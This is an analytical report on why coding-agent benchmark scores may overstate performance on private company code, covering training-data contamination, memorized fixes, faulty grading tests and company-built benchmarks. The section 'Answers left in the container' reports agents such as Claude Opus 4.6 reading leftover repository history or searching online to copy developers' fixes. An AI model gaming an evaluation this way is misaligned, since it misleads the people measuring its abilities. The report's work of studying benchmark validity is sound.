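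Harder comparison tasks could explain some of this drop. In every row of the table, 21 to 27% of issues mention the right path, so the clues in the text are similar. But a later issue may concern a file that didn't exist when a model's training data was collected. A model would then do better on old issues because it knew the project's old layout, even if it had never seen the fixes.

In another test, Liang and colleagues cut the functions that needed fixing out of a file and had models rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured the share of five-token sequences that matched the developers' version (a token is a word or part of a word). For Claude Opus 4, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on later issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other popular projects. OpenAI's o3-mini did not exceed 4% on any of these groups, so models differ greatly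 in how much of the developers' code they reproduce.

The researchers also gave models only the lines just before a change. The models reproduced at least one of the developers' changes word for word on 11.7 to 31.6% of the tasks. Some matches may be good guesses, because about a third of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified change only one or two lines, and the researchers didn't run this test on other tasks for comparison.

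Prathifkumar and colleagues compared SWE-bench Verified with two other collections of issues from popular Python projects. They took 500 issues from BeetleBox, a large set of bug reports, and 159 from two batches of SWE-rebench, which keeps adding new GitHub issues. They report that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 were almost six times better on SWE-bench Verified than on BeetleBox at naming every file the developers had edited, and about three times better than on SWE-rebench. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5, which also received a list of all the repository's files in half of the tests.

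| Source of the issues | Every file, issue only (%) | At least one file, issue only (%) | Every file, with list (%) | At least one file, with list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0 | 72.8 | 76.0 | 83.6 |
| BeetleBox | 12.2 | 43.0 | 21.0 | 68.6 |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4 | 34.9 | 43.1 | 87.2 |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0 | 34.0 | 28.0 | 74.0 |

Many of the fixes in the comparison sets change several files, which makes it harder to name every file. The results with the list confirm this, because a model can name one correct file and miss others only if the fix changes several. Claude 3.5 did this on 47.6% of the BeetleBox issues (68.6% minus 21.0%), so at least that share of its fixes change several files. The same subtraction gives at least 44% and 46% for the two SWE-rebench batches. On SWE-bench Verified, more than 80% of the fixes change a single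 file, according to earlier work cited in *RepoMirage* (2026), a study of how coding agents use a repository.

Counting an answer as correct if it names at least one correct file removes this problem. If anything, it favors the comparison tasks, because a fix that covers several files gives the model more chances to be right. Claude 3.5 still did about twice as well on SWE-bench Verified as on the comparison tasks when it saw only the issue. Harder tasks therefore explain much of the sixfold advantage, but probably not all.

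When models are given the list of files, the advantage shrinks again, and on the January batch Claude 3.5 did slightly better than on SWE-bench Verified. An agent in a real benchmark run can always list and search the files, so remembering a path should help it less than the issue-only tests suggest. Remembering the path may still save the agent effort. When Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories, more than 80% of the agents' extra actions went into exploring the code, and the rest went into editing and testing.

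### Exposure without remembered answers

A model can benefit from what it saw in training without remembering any fix, for example because it knows the repository. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested for such knowledge with code snippets that recur often in a project but contain a word rarely found outside it. Each model was given the code before the rare word and had to supply the word. Every closed model analyzed passed often enough to suggest that its training data included all the repositories in SWE-bench Verified.

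A programmer who has worked with Django for years has the same kind of advantage, and it isn't cheating. But that familiarity would help little with software built on a company's own internal framework, so a score on familiar projects will overstate how well a model does there.

Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble the benchmark. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) examined seven open models that other groups had trained further on records of agents resolving issues. This training had raised their SWE-bench Verified scores by 13 to 33 points. The paper compared each model with the version before this training on three other kinds of tasks, all from Django, which supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified. The models had to write a method from its description, complete a half-written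 method, and find and repair a damaged method. A fourth test used programming puzzles from the LiveCodeBench benchmark.

The trained models did worse than the originals in 18 of the 28 comparisons. Six of the seven became worse at repairing damaged methods, which is the closest of the four tests to fixing bugs. Six became better at writing methods, but by less than 5 points. Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, and some of the largest losses came from two models that sometimes no longer followed the instructions.

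The gains on SWE-bench Verified may still be real. The four tests gave the models no tools, while an agent on SWE-bench has to search a repository, run commands and edit files. The models may have mostly learned how to do that, which could also help them fix issues in private code. But the results show that a model can improve a lot on one benchmark without improving on other coding work in the same project. They may not apply to the leading commercial models, whose developers train them on a much wider range of tasks.

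Developers can fit an agent to a benchmark without training the model, by testing it there repeatedly and keeping the changes that raise its score. Suppose a developer notices that an agent keeps running Django's tests with the wrong command, and adds the right command to the harness's instructions. The change could raise the SWE-bench Verified score by several points, but it wouldn't help a company that writes Java. After a hundred such changes, the harness suits the benchmark better than it suits most other code.

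Some of the changes that developers keep won't have helped. In *SWE-Touch*, each model's scores on SWE-bench Verified varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.8 to 3.5 points. If a developer tries 20 equally good versions of a harness, and the scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best score will on average be about 2.8 points above the true level. Running the winning version again would reveal this luck, but not the advantage from the Django command, which appears on every run of the public tasks and disappears only on other code.

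### How many points exposure adds

Wu and colleagues give the most detailed estimate of how many benchmark tasks models have seen in training. AI developers usually train on recent copies of public repositories, so a model probably never saw a fix that the project's developers had replaced with other code before the model's training data ended. Wu and colleagues found that this applied to 174 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for Claude 4 and 149 for GPT-5. When they tested the method on open models with known training data, it correctly identified 98% of the fixes that were in the data and wrongly identified about 10% of the other fixes as being in it.

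On the tasks that remained, the ten best submissions to the leaderboard scored 4 to 8 points lower, a relative drop of 5 to 12%. But these tasks are also harder. Of the tasks that remained for Claude 4, 14% would take an engineer one to four hours, compared with 8% of the full benchmark. The last column of the table corrects for this by giving each of the benchmark's four difficulty levels the same weight it has in the full set.

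| Model | All 500 tasks (%) | Probably unseen fixes (%) | Drop (points) | Drop at equal difficulty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22.4 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 47.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 | 11.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 62.8 | 51.8 | 11.0 | 7.6 |
| OpenAI o3 | 68.2 | 58.9 | 9.3 | 6.0 |
| Claude 4 | 76.8 | 70.1 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 64.4 | 7.4 | 4.1 |

For the two newest models in the table, the correction removes about half of the drop. The remaining 3 to 4 points could be chance, since the margin of error is about 6 points. That estimate could also be too low, because a model may have read about a fix in an issue thread or seen it in an older copy of the code.

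Wu and colleagues found that the relative drop shrank from 42.5% for GPT-4 to about 5% for the best-scoring model of 2025, and they take this as a sign that newer models generalize better. The decline is smaller in points, since GPT-4 scored low to begin with and its 42.5% drop was only 9.5 points. Some decline remains after correcting for difficulty. That would make sense if newer models can solve most of the tasks without help, because having seen the answer doesn't help a model with a problem it would have solved anyway.

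They also stress that among tasks that take one to four hours, each of the ten best submissions scored 20 to 29% lower, in relative terms, on those with probably unseen fixes than on the whole group. This finding is based on few tasks. Claude 4's best submission resolved 14 of the 42 tasks in the group, and 6 of the 25 with probably unseen fixes. At its rate for the whole group, it would have resolved about 8 of those 25, so its 28% drop is a difference of about two tasks.

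Having seen a fix also doesn't guarantee success. Wu and colleagues found 30 tasks that all ten of the best submissions failed, even though the models had probably seen the fix. In 16 of these, the agents looked for the fault in the wrong place. All ten submissions also resolved 61 tasks whose fixes were probably new to the models.

*DDBench* (2026) found little sign of memorization. It tests agents on real bugs in distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. The bugs and their fixes are public. The researchers compared the agents' 204 successful patches with the developers' fixes and found that 44 didn't share a single line with them. Of the 155 others they could analyze in detail, 38 were equivalent to the developers' fix, but none was identical. Success also didn't depend on how recent a bug was or how popular the project was, though one would expect it to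 if memory mattered much. The researchers note that they can't rule out memorization, and a model could well remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently.

Chen and colleagues found larger drops, of 6.0 to 14.4 points, when they disguised the repositories, though they tested the model with the largest drop only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Wu and colleagues, who left the familiar repository in place and measured how much it helps to have seen the fix. Disguising a repository also stops the model from using what it knows about the project's names and layout, and that knowledge may help more than remembering a fix.

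Nobody has published an estimate of how many points remembered fixes add on SWE-Bench Pro. The signs of contamination are much stronger on SWE-bench Verified. If remembered fixes add no more points on Pro than on Verified, they probably explain only a small part of GPT-5.4's 16-point gap between Pro's public and commercial sets. Familiarity with the public projects could explain more of the gap.

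## Faulty tests and answers left in the test environment

Models' memory of fixes probably explains only part of the gap between public and private scores, and faulty grading may explain another part. Auditors of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro have found many tests that fail correct patches or pass wrong ones, and some test environments contained the answers.

### How a test misjudges a patch

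Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, comes with a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. In one SWE-bench Verified task, a user asks for the diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, a name the user's request doesn't mention. OpenAI points out that the hidden tests import the function by that name. If a model puts the same logic in a function with another name, the test file fails to load and the model gets no credit, which is a false rejection if its diagrams are correct.

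Some tests reject correct patches because they check for work that the task doesn't ask for. One task comes from a pull request that fixed three problems in one SymPy function. The task description covers only one of the problems but the tests cover all three, so models often made the requested fix and still failed. Tests can also contradict the description. Morph reports a SWE-Bench Pro task from the music server Navidrome in which the description requires a function to return an empty value, but the test expects a value whose ID is "1". The reference patch passes because it doesn't follow the description.

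False acceptances come from tests that check too little. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that changes how Django passes a database password to PostgreSQL's command-line program. The new method works only with text, so the reference patch converts the password to text first. The original test tries only "secret", which is already text. Yu and colleagues found 25 patches that leave out the conversion and still pass, including one from the agent at the top of the leaderboard. With these patches, Django would fail if someone had entered the password as a number.

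Whether those 25 patches are wrong is debatable. The request was to change how Django passes the password, and few people enter a password as a number. A test that requires the conversion catches a real bug, but it also checks for something the request doesn't mention, much like the SymPy tests. Auditors disagree about whether such tests are fair, which is one reason the error rates they report differ so much.

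### Audits of whole tasks

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks reviewed, or 82 of 138. These were difficult tasks, chosen from the benchmark's 500 because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and a second team checked every problem they reported. In 49 of the faulty tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't give, in 26 they checked for extra features, and the other 7 had various problems.

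Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. The share of faulty tasks could be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the benchmark's tasks. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests accept some solutions, but they may accept wrong ones too.

OpenAI audited the public set of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, five months after recommending it, and described the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the 286 in two ways. In one, AI agents with access to the code and tests investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five engineers judged each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30%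 of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The engineers formed their own view before they could see the automated analysis, but both reviews covered only tasks that the filter had flagged, so they would have missed any faulty tasks among the other 445. The engineers called tests that check too little the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1%.

Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks. Other researchers therefore can't check the verdicts or recalculate scores on the sound tasks alone.

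Models can pass faulty tasks. The best score OpenAI cites for the public set is 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 of the 249 broken ones. Tests that check too little would explain some of these passes, but the engineers gave that as the main problem for only about 69 tasks. For the other passes, the model may have guessed the names and behavior that the developers chose, remembered them from training, or found the answer in the test environment. The engineers may also have judged some sound tasks to be broken.

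### Audits of graded patches

In May 2026, the company Datacurve checked how SWE-Bench Pro's tests had graded models' attempts. According to Morph, Datacurve found that the tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted incorrect ones 8.5% of the time. Scale hasn't confirmed these figures, and Datacurve had an interest in finding faults because it published the audit alongside its rival benchmark, DeepSWE. OpenAI had mixed interests in its own audit, because strict tests lower its models' scores but the result forced it to withdraw its advice.

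Morph concludes from Datacurve's figures of 24% and 8.5% that the tests misgraded about a third of all attempts. That is true only if both figures are shares of all attempts and can be added. If the tests instead rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of incorrect ones, the overall error rate is between 8.5% and 24%. The calculations below use this second reading.

Yu and colleagues wrote stricter tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, mostly with GPT-5, to find wrong patches that pass the existing tests. They did this in two stages. First, GPT-5 wrote extra tests based on the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, and loosened any that depended on incidental details of the reference patch. The researchers' software traced which nearby lines affect the changed lines or depend on them, and GPT-5 added tests for any of those lines that the tests didn't yet run.

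In the second stage, GPT-5 wrote patches that passed the original tests but contained a subtle mistake. Three language models voted on whether each patch behaved differently from the reference patch. When a wrong patch passed the improved tests, GPT-5 wrote a new test to catch it. When a patch as good as the reference failed a test, GPT-5 loosened that test.

The researchers then ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 best agents on the leaderboard. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The agents' scores fell by 14.6 points on average. The leader's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

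Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests by hand and corrected those for 53 of the 500 tasks, which were too closely tied to the reference patch. Without those 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%, and the average drop is 11.2 points. Two of the researchers also examined 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 of the rejections to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, such as patches that handle the main case but miss an unusual one.

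*UTBoost* (2025), an earlier study with the same lead author, also used language models to write extra tests, but it found far fewer tasks with insufficient tests, only 26 in SWE-bench Verified. On those 26 tasks, 92 of the 584 passing patches were wrong. When Yu and colleagues ran the UTBoost tests on their 11,041 newer patches, the tests rejected only 105, or about 1%. The number of false acceptances researchers find therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly they test the patches and whether they count a missed edge case as a failure.

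Yu and colleagues also tried their method on 150 public tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where the scores of 13 agents fell by 16.5 points on average. That is slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified, but the comparison exaggerates the problem on Pro because the researchers sampled only tasks that at least one agent had passed. The agents therefore had more passes to lose than in a sample of all the tasks. The result still shows that a benchmark can be hard for models and have weak tests.

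### What grading errors do to a score

Both kinds of error affect the observed score, in opposite directions:

observed score = true score × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − true score) × false acceptance rate

Suppose a model's true score is 70%, meaning its patches are correct for 70% of tasks, and the tests have Datacurve's error rates. The model gets credit for 76% of its correct patches, which adds 53.2 points to its observed score, and for 8.5% of its wrong ones, which adds another 2.6. Its observed score is therefore about 56%.

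The table shows how test error rates on a public and a private set can change the gap between their scores. "Strict" tests have Datacurve's error rates, and "lenient" tests reject 5% of correct patches and accept 20% of wrong ones.

| Public tests | Private tests | True scores, public and private (%) | Observed scores, public and private (%) | Observed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lenient | strict | 70 and 70 | 73 and 56 | 17 |
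| strict | strict | 70 and 60 | 56 and 49 | 7 |
| strict | lenient | 70 and 60 | 56 and 65 | −9 |

In the top row, the tests alone produce a 17-point gap, slightly more than the 15.7-point gap between GPT-5.4's scores on the public and commercial sets of SWE-Bench Pro. In the middle row, the tests are equally bad on both sets and shrink a real 10-point gap by about a third. In the bottom row, the model scores higher on private code although it is worse at it.

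The formula treats the error rates as fixed, but they depend on the patches as well as the tests. If the tests rejected 24% of every model's correct patches, even a perfect model would score only 76%, but the best score on the public set is already above 80%. This suggests that either newer models' correct patches pass the tests more often or Datacurve's figure was too high.

Exposure can also lower the false rejection rate, since a model may have memorized names such as `get_annotation`. Suppose the tests are equally strict on public and private code, but memorization cuts false rejections on the public set from 24% to 10%. A model that writes correct patches for 70% of the tasks in each set would then score 66% on the public set and 56% on the private one, and exposure would account for the whole 10-point gap.

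Nobody appears to have published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's commercial set. OpenAI's audit and the tests that Yu and colleagues wrote cover only the public set. Scale prepared the commercial tasks the same way, so they probably have similar faults, but outsiders can't check this without access to the code.

Faulty tests could change the size of the gap considerably. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scores 61.5% on the public set and 51.5% on the commercial set. If Datacurve's error rates apply to both sets, the model's true scores are about 79% and 64%, and the gap grows from 10 points to 15. But if tests on the commercial set reject 37% of correct solutions instead of 24%, the model performs equally well on both sets, and faulty tests explain the whole gap.

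Private benchmarks are harder to audit than public ones. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's internal Expert-SWE benchmark as an example. The company reported scores of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4 but didn't describe the tasks or how it had checked them. Ganhotra argues that developers should publish audit results with every score, including those on internal benchmarks. Secrecy protects a benchmark from contamination but prevents outsiders from finding tests like the ones in the pylint task.

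### Answers left in the container

Rewinding a repository to the version before a fix doesn't delete the later versions from its history. SWE-Bench Pro runs each task in a container, a self-contained copy of the software the task needs. The public set's containers included the full history, so an agent could find the developers' finished code for its task and copy it.

The Center for AI Safety found agents doing this when it ran the benchmark and collected records of their attempts. Some agents also looked up the repaired code online in the original project.

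The most direct measurement of how often this happened comes from a March 2026 bug report on mini-swe-agent, the simpler harness that Scale used for its newer scores. According to Morph, the person who filed the report ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and found that it exploited the history in 21% of them. With 100 tasks, the margin of error is about 8 points. Datacurve later marked Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 as having cheated on more than 12% of the tasks it reviewed, but did not flag GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 for this. The older SWE-Agent harness also left the history in place, but Morph says it hid the folder from file listings, so agents were less likely to notice it.

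Copying the answer raises a score only on tasks the model would otherwise have failed. If Opus 4.6 could have solved half of those 21 tasks without copying, the leftover history added about 10 points to its score.

The true effect may be smaller. The Center for AI Safety hid the original history from the agent, replaced it with one containing only the starting version, and blocked access to GitHub. In its tests, Opus 4.6 resolved 56.7% of the public tasks, compared with Anthropic's reported 53.4% and 51.9% in Scale's run. Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, close to Anthropic's reported 51.6%. The harnesses differ, so these comparisons don't directly measure the effect of the history, but both models roughly matched or exceeded their published scores without it. The Center warns that other copies of the benchmark may still have the problem, and that stronger models may find ways around its repairs.

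Keeping code private stops an agent from finding the fix on the internet, but not from finding it inside the container. A company that builds tasks from its own repository can leave later versions in its history just as easily as Scale did.

The effect on the gap between public and private scores depends on which containers include later history. Suppose a model can resolve 60% of the public tasks and 50% of the private ones without copying, and it copies the answer in a random 21% of tasks whenever the history is there. If only the public containers include the history, the public score rises to about 68%, and the gap grows from 10 points to 18. If both sets include it, the private score also rises, to about 61%, and the gap shrinks to 8 points. Scale hasn't said whether the commercial containers included later history, or whether its newer scores come from the repaired version of mini-swe-agent.

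Other faults in the test environment lower scores. A report to Scale in July 2026 described a 60-second time limit on each task's tests, which affected people who ran the benchmark on their own machines. If the tests took longer, as they often do in the Go and JavaScript projects, the software counted the task as unresolved and showed no error.

On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines, for example because their tests need internet access. It notes that OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5. A model that resolves 75% of 477 tasks would score under 72% if the other 23 counted as failures. If a company counts every crashed test as a failure by the model, its private score can therefore be lower than a developer's published score even when the model does equally good work.

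### Scale's revised public set

Scale released a revised public set on September 22, 2026. According to Morph, it has 642 tasks from 11 repositories, 89 fewer than the original, and includes a harder subset called HARD-51. Agents now work offline, and grading takes place in a fresh container, so nothing an agent changed outside its patch can affect the result. Working offline stops agents from looking up fixes on the internet, but it wouldn't stop them from reading any later history left in the container.

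Scale reports that the reference patches pass the tests for all 642 tasks. This confirms that the tests run, but it doesn't show that they accept other correct solutions, since the reference patch for the pylint task would pass the same check. The revision also removed fewer tasks than OpenAI considered broken. If all 642 tasks come from the original set, the revision still contains at least 111 of the 200 that OpenAI's agent review identified, which Scale must have either repaired or judged sound.

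The leading models score about 99% on the revised set, far above the 80.3% that OpenAI cited for the original set in July. Removing tasks can't explain the whole difference. Even if the July model had failed all 89 of the removed tasks, its 587 passes would be only 91% of the remaining 642. The rest of the increase must come from repaired tests, better models or more exposure to the tasks. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because Morph found no scores on the original set for two of the models at 99%, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Running an older model such as GPT-5.4 on both versions, with the same harness, would show how much the revision alone raises scores.

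A score of 99% shows that the revised tests reject few of the leading models' correct patches, since false rejections can affect at most 1% of the tasks. The score doesn't measure false acceptances, which would raise it, or show how the tests would treat a model that had never seen the tasks and had to guess the names the developers chose.

The revision makes scores harder to compare. Anyone who downloads the public set without choosing a version now gets the 642 tasks, so a score published since September could refer to either version. The commercial set hasn't had a similar revision. If a model wrote correct patches for 99% of the commercial tasks, and the tests there had the error rates Datacurve reported, it would score about 75%. If it also scored 99% on the revised public set, the faulty tests alone would make it look 24 points worse on private code.

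## Tests built from companies' own repositories and requests

The commercial set of SWE-Bench Pro uses private code, but its task descriptions are more complete than most requests at work. Other companies have built tests from their own or licensed repositories, and some of these tests use requests that developers actually made. The best scores on three of them are 58%, 39% and 21%. All three use private code, so the range probably comes from how each company chose and graded its tasks, and from which models it tested.

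### What makes company work different

Large companies often have their own libraries for routine jobs such as recording errors in a log. *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (Finkler, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from proprietary code. A developer has to fill in a logging call with an error code, a severity level and the variables to record, with special markers before and after the variables. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was given the whole file up to that point but left out the severity level, the markers and most of the variables. A much smaller IBM model, which the researchers had trained on the repository, gave usable values for every required item, though its severity level differed from the developer's.

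An agent might do better than GPT-OSS-120B here, because it can search the repository and copy the pattern from other logging calls. The right severity level is harder to look up because it depends on the developer's judgment. Better search tools therefore help with only some of the unfamiliar details in company code.

Companies' requests also differ from those in public benchmarks. *ProdCodeBench* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) studied what engineers at Meta type into an AI coding assistant. The engineers use internal vocabulary, such as "GK" for the system that switches features on and off. They refer to earlier changes by number, and they ask the assistant to find an existing pattern and apply it elsewhere. In one prompt, an engineer complains that a search filter is "not working properly" and tells the assistant to look at another file and make the filter work the same way (quoted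 in Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well do public benchmarks predict AI coding agent performance in production?*).

Developers also tend to explain what they want bit by bit. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, turned records of developers' conversations with coding agents into benchmark tasks. In 87.6% of the tasks, some requirements came from messages after the first. The researchers also had a model write task descriptions from different parts of the record. For work that took a single session, descriptions based on the opening message covered 49% of the requirements, while those based on the whole conversation covered 78%. A benchmark that gave models only the opening message would often test for things the developer hadn't asked for yet.

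### How Meta chose the Harvest tasks

Jha and colleagues built a benchmark from the Meta engineers' sessions. In the current version of their paper, the method is called REAP and the benchmark Harvest. Harvest has 132 tasks, each with an engineer's original prompt, the code change that Meta merged, and at least one fail-to-pass test. Hack, a language that Meta developed from PHP, accounts for 47.7% of the tasks and Python for 18.9%, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership. New features and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) are more common in Harvest than bug fixes, which make up most of SWE-bench Verified.

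SWE-bench rewinds a repository to the moment before a fix, but Meta can't easily do that. It keeps many projects in one huge repository, and its search and build tools run as services that follow the latest code. Old versions of its compilers expire after 30 to 365 days. REAP therefore takes the current code and removes only the change in question. It then applies a series of filters, each excluding some kinds of work.

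| What REAP keeps | What this excludes |
|---|---|
| conversations with a single prompt | work that needed clarification or correction |
| prompts that led to a merged change, with no other conversation behind it | abandoned attempts and work spread over several conversations |
| changes that it can cleanly remove from today's code | changes that conflict with later work |
| requests that automated tests can check | documentation, purely visual changes and open-ended investigations |
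| changes with reliable fail-to-pass tests | poorly tested code and many deletions of unused code |

Jha and colleagues acknowledge that REAP's filters, which cut tens of thousands of candidate changes to 132 tasks, probably favor cleaner and better-specified work. For example, REAP can keep an engineer's request to add a field to a report if the assistant does it in one go, but not a request that takes two days and 12 messages to find out why a page loads slowly.

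The filters also favor work that AI can already do. Jha and colleagues reported in the first version of the paper that AI had written every character of about 65% of the merged changes. They point out that these tasks partly measure whether a model can reproduce a solution that it or a similar model has already produced.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on Harvest, 58.2%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 57.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 came last of the five models with 42.9%. With 132 tasks, the margin of error on each score is about 8 points, so the top three are effectively tied.

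The test environment lacks any unsaved or uncommitted work that the engineer had open at the time, which may partly explain why the score was only 58% on tasks that an AI assistant had already helped to complete. Meta plans to restore this work in future versions. Models are also inconsistent. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, three attempts by the same model at the same task gave mixed results 22.8% of the time.

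The paper's first version reported much higher scores, from 53.2% to 72.2% for four models. One of those models, Haiku 4.5, scored at least 10 points lower in the later version, although the code came from the same company. Meta regularly replaces old tasks with new ones, and it may also have changed the filters or the harness. A private score can depend heavily on which of a company's tasks are in the test.

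### What better tools and written conventions add

Jha and colleagues also compared two harnesses on Meta's code, a basic one and one with about three times as many tools, including code navigation and automatic checks for errors. Models solved more tasks with the richer harness. GPT-5.1 Codex often ran out of steps with the basic harness, where 48.5% of its tool calls were file searches, compared with 11.6% with the richer one.

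Opus 4.6 was far ahead of GPT-5.1 Codex in the basic harness, but the two did about equally well in the richer one. A company that tried both models with only basic tools could conclude that GPT-5.1 Codex was much worse at its code, when the model mainly needed a better way to find things.

Some of Meta's teams write context files, which explain their coding conventions, build systems and usual patterns. Giving these files to the models raised the solve rate in the basic harness by 6.4 percentage points, or about eight tasks out of 132. The files helped most with languages that have many company-specific conventions. They slightly lowered the solve rate in the richer harness, perhaps because the models could already find the information they needed.

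A low score on private code can therefore be partly due to missing tools or documentation, which a company can supply. But the best model still failed over 40% of the tasks on Harvest, so these changes leave much of the difficulty in place.

### The same method on public and private code

Lu and colleagues used the same method to build tasks from public and private code, which allows a more direct comparison. They took 242 tasks from 61 public repositories and 56 from one internal TypeScript repository of about 473,000 lines. One AI agent combined the requirements from each conversation into one description, and a separate agent running the same model wrote the tests. The developers' solution had to pass the tests, and versions of it with deliberate mistakes had to fail.

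A solution also had to pass a quality check, in which a language model judged whether the code was clear, well designed and consistent with the rest of the repository. The researchers ran one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, on both groups of tasks with three harnesses.

| Harness | Public tasks (%) | Private tasks (%) | Gap (points) | Gap without the quality check (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 26.4 | 20.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
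| Pi | 26.0 | 17.3 | 8.7 | 7.9 |
| OpenCode | 25.2 | 15.5 | 9.7 | 4.3 |

Terra did worse on the private tasks in every harness, but the margin of error on each gap is about 11 points. The three rows aren't independent evidence, because they use the same tasks. There is also only one private repository, so the gap could reflect that repository's size or language.

The quality check rejected 13 of the 103 private solutions that passed the tests, or 12.6%, compared with 2.1% on the public tasks. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the internal repository's strict architecture and local conventions. But ten of the 13 rejections came from OpenCode and only one from Codex, although both had the same number of solutions that passed the tests. The same model could evidently follow most of the conventions in Codex but often missed them in OpenCode.

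Faulty tests may partly explain the low scores on both groups. In a check of 30 public tasks whose tests had needed revision, the final tests still rejected 34% of the Terra solutions that another model judged correct. The tests for those 30 tasks are probably worse than average, and the check didn't cover the private tasks.

### The tax-billing task in Real-SWE

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from private code that the company licensed from other businesses. Some tasks require changes across several services, and AI agents may have to use databases, cloud software or tools such as Slack and email.

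One task concerns a service that issues invoices for many businesses. The request, about 170 words long, explains that every invoice is coming out without tax and that billing reopens on Monday. The agent has to make the service charge the right tax in each case:

- An exempt customer pays no tax, whatever the business's settings.
- Some businesses set their own tax rate.
- Some want the tax to depend on where the buyer is. For these, the service has to send both addresses, the priced items and the business's product category to TaxJar, an outside tax service.
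- Some businesses collect no tax at all.

For example, if a business has set an 8% tax rate and sells goods for $200, the invoice should show the rate, $16 in tax and a total of $216. If the customer is exempt, the total should be $200.

The agent also has to meet requirements beyond the tax calculation. TaxJar has a test version and a live version, and the service must use the one that matches the business's account. If TaxJar rejects an address, the service must report the problem but still issue the invoice. Once an invoice is settled, the service must file the sale with TaxJar under the invoice's number. Invoices between European parties must show both sides' VAT registrations.

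The request doesn't include where the code stores exemptions, how it marks test accounts or how it records that an invoice has been settled, so the agent has to find this in the code and the connected services. Specific Labs requires everything the tests check to be stated in the request or reasonably easy to discover.

An agent can easily get most of this right and still cause damage. It might calculate every tax correctly but file sales from test accounts with the live tax service. The invoices would look fine, but the company's tax records would include sales that never happened. A typical SWE-bench fix is confined to one function, so it has fewer chances to go wrong in this way.

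### Why 80 runs are less than they seem

Specific Labs tested eight models, each in a harness engineers would normally use with it, and ran each model eight times on every task. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 38.8% and GPT-6 Astra 33.8%. The other six scored between 16.2% and 31.2%.

Fable's score comes from 31 successes in 80 runs, eight on each of ten tasks. A model that solves a task once is likely to solve it again, so the margin of error is larger than the roughly 11 points it would be for 80 different tasks.

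The repeated runs in the study by Lu and colleagues give a rough estimate of this effect's strength. The models solved about 27% of tasks on average. If the runs had been independent, about 59% of the groups of three runs would have had mixed results, but only 22.8% did. This corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.6 in the formula √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is now the number of runs per task. With eight runs per task, the margin grows 2.3-fold, to about 24 points, so Fable's success rate on similar tasks could be anywhere from about 14% to 63%.

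Even a thousand runs per task would only shrink the margin of error to about 23 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from which ten tasks the company picked. Running 80 different tasks once each would cost about the same as the current test and cut the margin by more than half.

The ranking is also uncertain, because Fable leads Astra by four successful runs, and a single task could account for all four if Fable solved it in half its runs and Astra in none.

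These calculations treat the ten tasks as a random sample of company work, which they aren't. Specific Labs looked for businesses with many users, strong engineering teams and demanding software. It describes the tasks as work with business consequences, such as billing and moving customers to new systems. A company's routine fixes could be much easier.

### Other companies' tests and their interests

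The financial technology company Ramp released Ramp SWE-Bench in June 2026, and critics said it was too easy. That would be a serious fault in a test for ranking the best models, since their scores would be close together. Easiness matters less in a test for estimating how much of a company's work AI can do, because a representative test should be easy if most of the company's requests are easy.

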